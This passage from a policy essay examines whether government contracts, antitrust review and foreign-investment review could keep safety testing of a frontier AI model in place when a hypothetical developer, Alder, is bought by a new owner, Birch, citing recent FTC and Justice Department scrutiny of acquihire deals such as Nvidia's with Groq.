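A government agency that uses Alder's model could write safety terms into its contract that require Alder to test every new version, give notice of a new owner, and let the agency cancel if it objected to that owner. These terms would not require a licensing agency, and they might preserve a promise to one testing institute that a general law would not cover.

Contractual controls depend on how much the buyer wants the government's business. Birch could give up the contract and keep the model, and if it bought only the weights, it would never have signed the contract. *Who Can Say No?* warns that a laboratory facing a costly halt could withdraw from a contract, restructure or move its work out of reach. The paper still supports contracts as a way to build expertise while legislators write the law. That seems right, as long as nobody treats contracts as a permanent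 solution.

### Antitrust and foreign-investment review

Antitrust agencies already have a waiting period, expert staff and the power to go to court. They have also begun to look at license-and-hire deals. The FTC can examine these deals even if the companies did not file for review, one of its commissioners said in Bloomberg's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). Its top antitrust official said in March that some of these deals appeared designed solely to avoid merger reporting, according to Koenig's *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule* (2026).

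Groq did not submit its deal with Nvidia for review. The Justice Department opened an investigation shortly after the companies announced the deal, according to The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia's licensing deal with Groq*. People familiar with the inquiry told the newspaper that the department might fine Nvidia but would probably not make it undo the deal, and that it might find no wrongdoing. Nvidia says it did not acquire Groq. Even a successful case would come long after the engineers had changed jobs. According to Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026), the FTC's chairman has said that no single rule determines when such a deal becomes a reportable acquisition. That leaves room for future buyers to try the same approach.

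The larger problem is that antitrust law assesses a deal's effect on competition. If Birch were an investment fund with no other AI business and no idea how to run a frontier model, an antitrust agency would have little reason to object. The agency might have a stronger case against a leading developer with an excellent safety team, because that buyer already competes with Alder. Conditions imposed in an antitrust case could preserve competition without preserving any of Alder's tests.

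Foreign-investment review comes closer to judging the owner. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, examines foreign purchases of American businesses for threats to national security. It can negotiate conditions that remain in force after the sale, and the president can block a deal. This could stop a hostile government from buying Alder through a front company. But the committee has no role if Birch is American, even if Birch would look after the weights badly.
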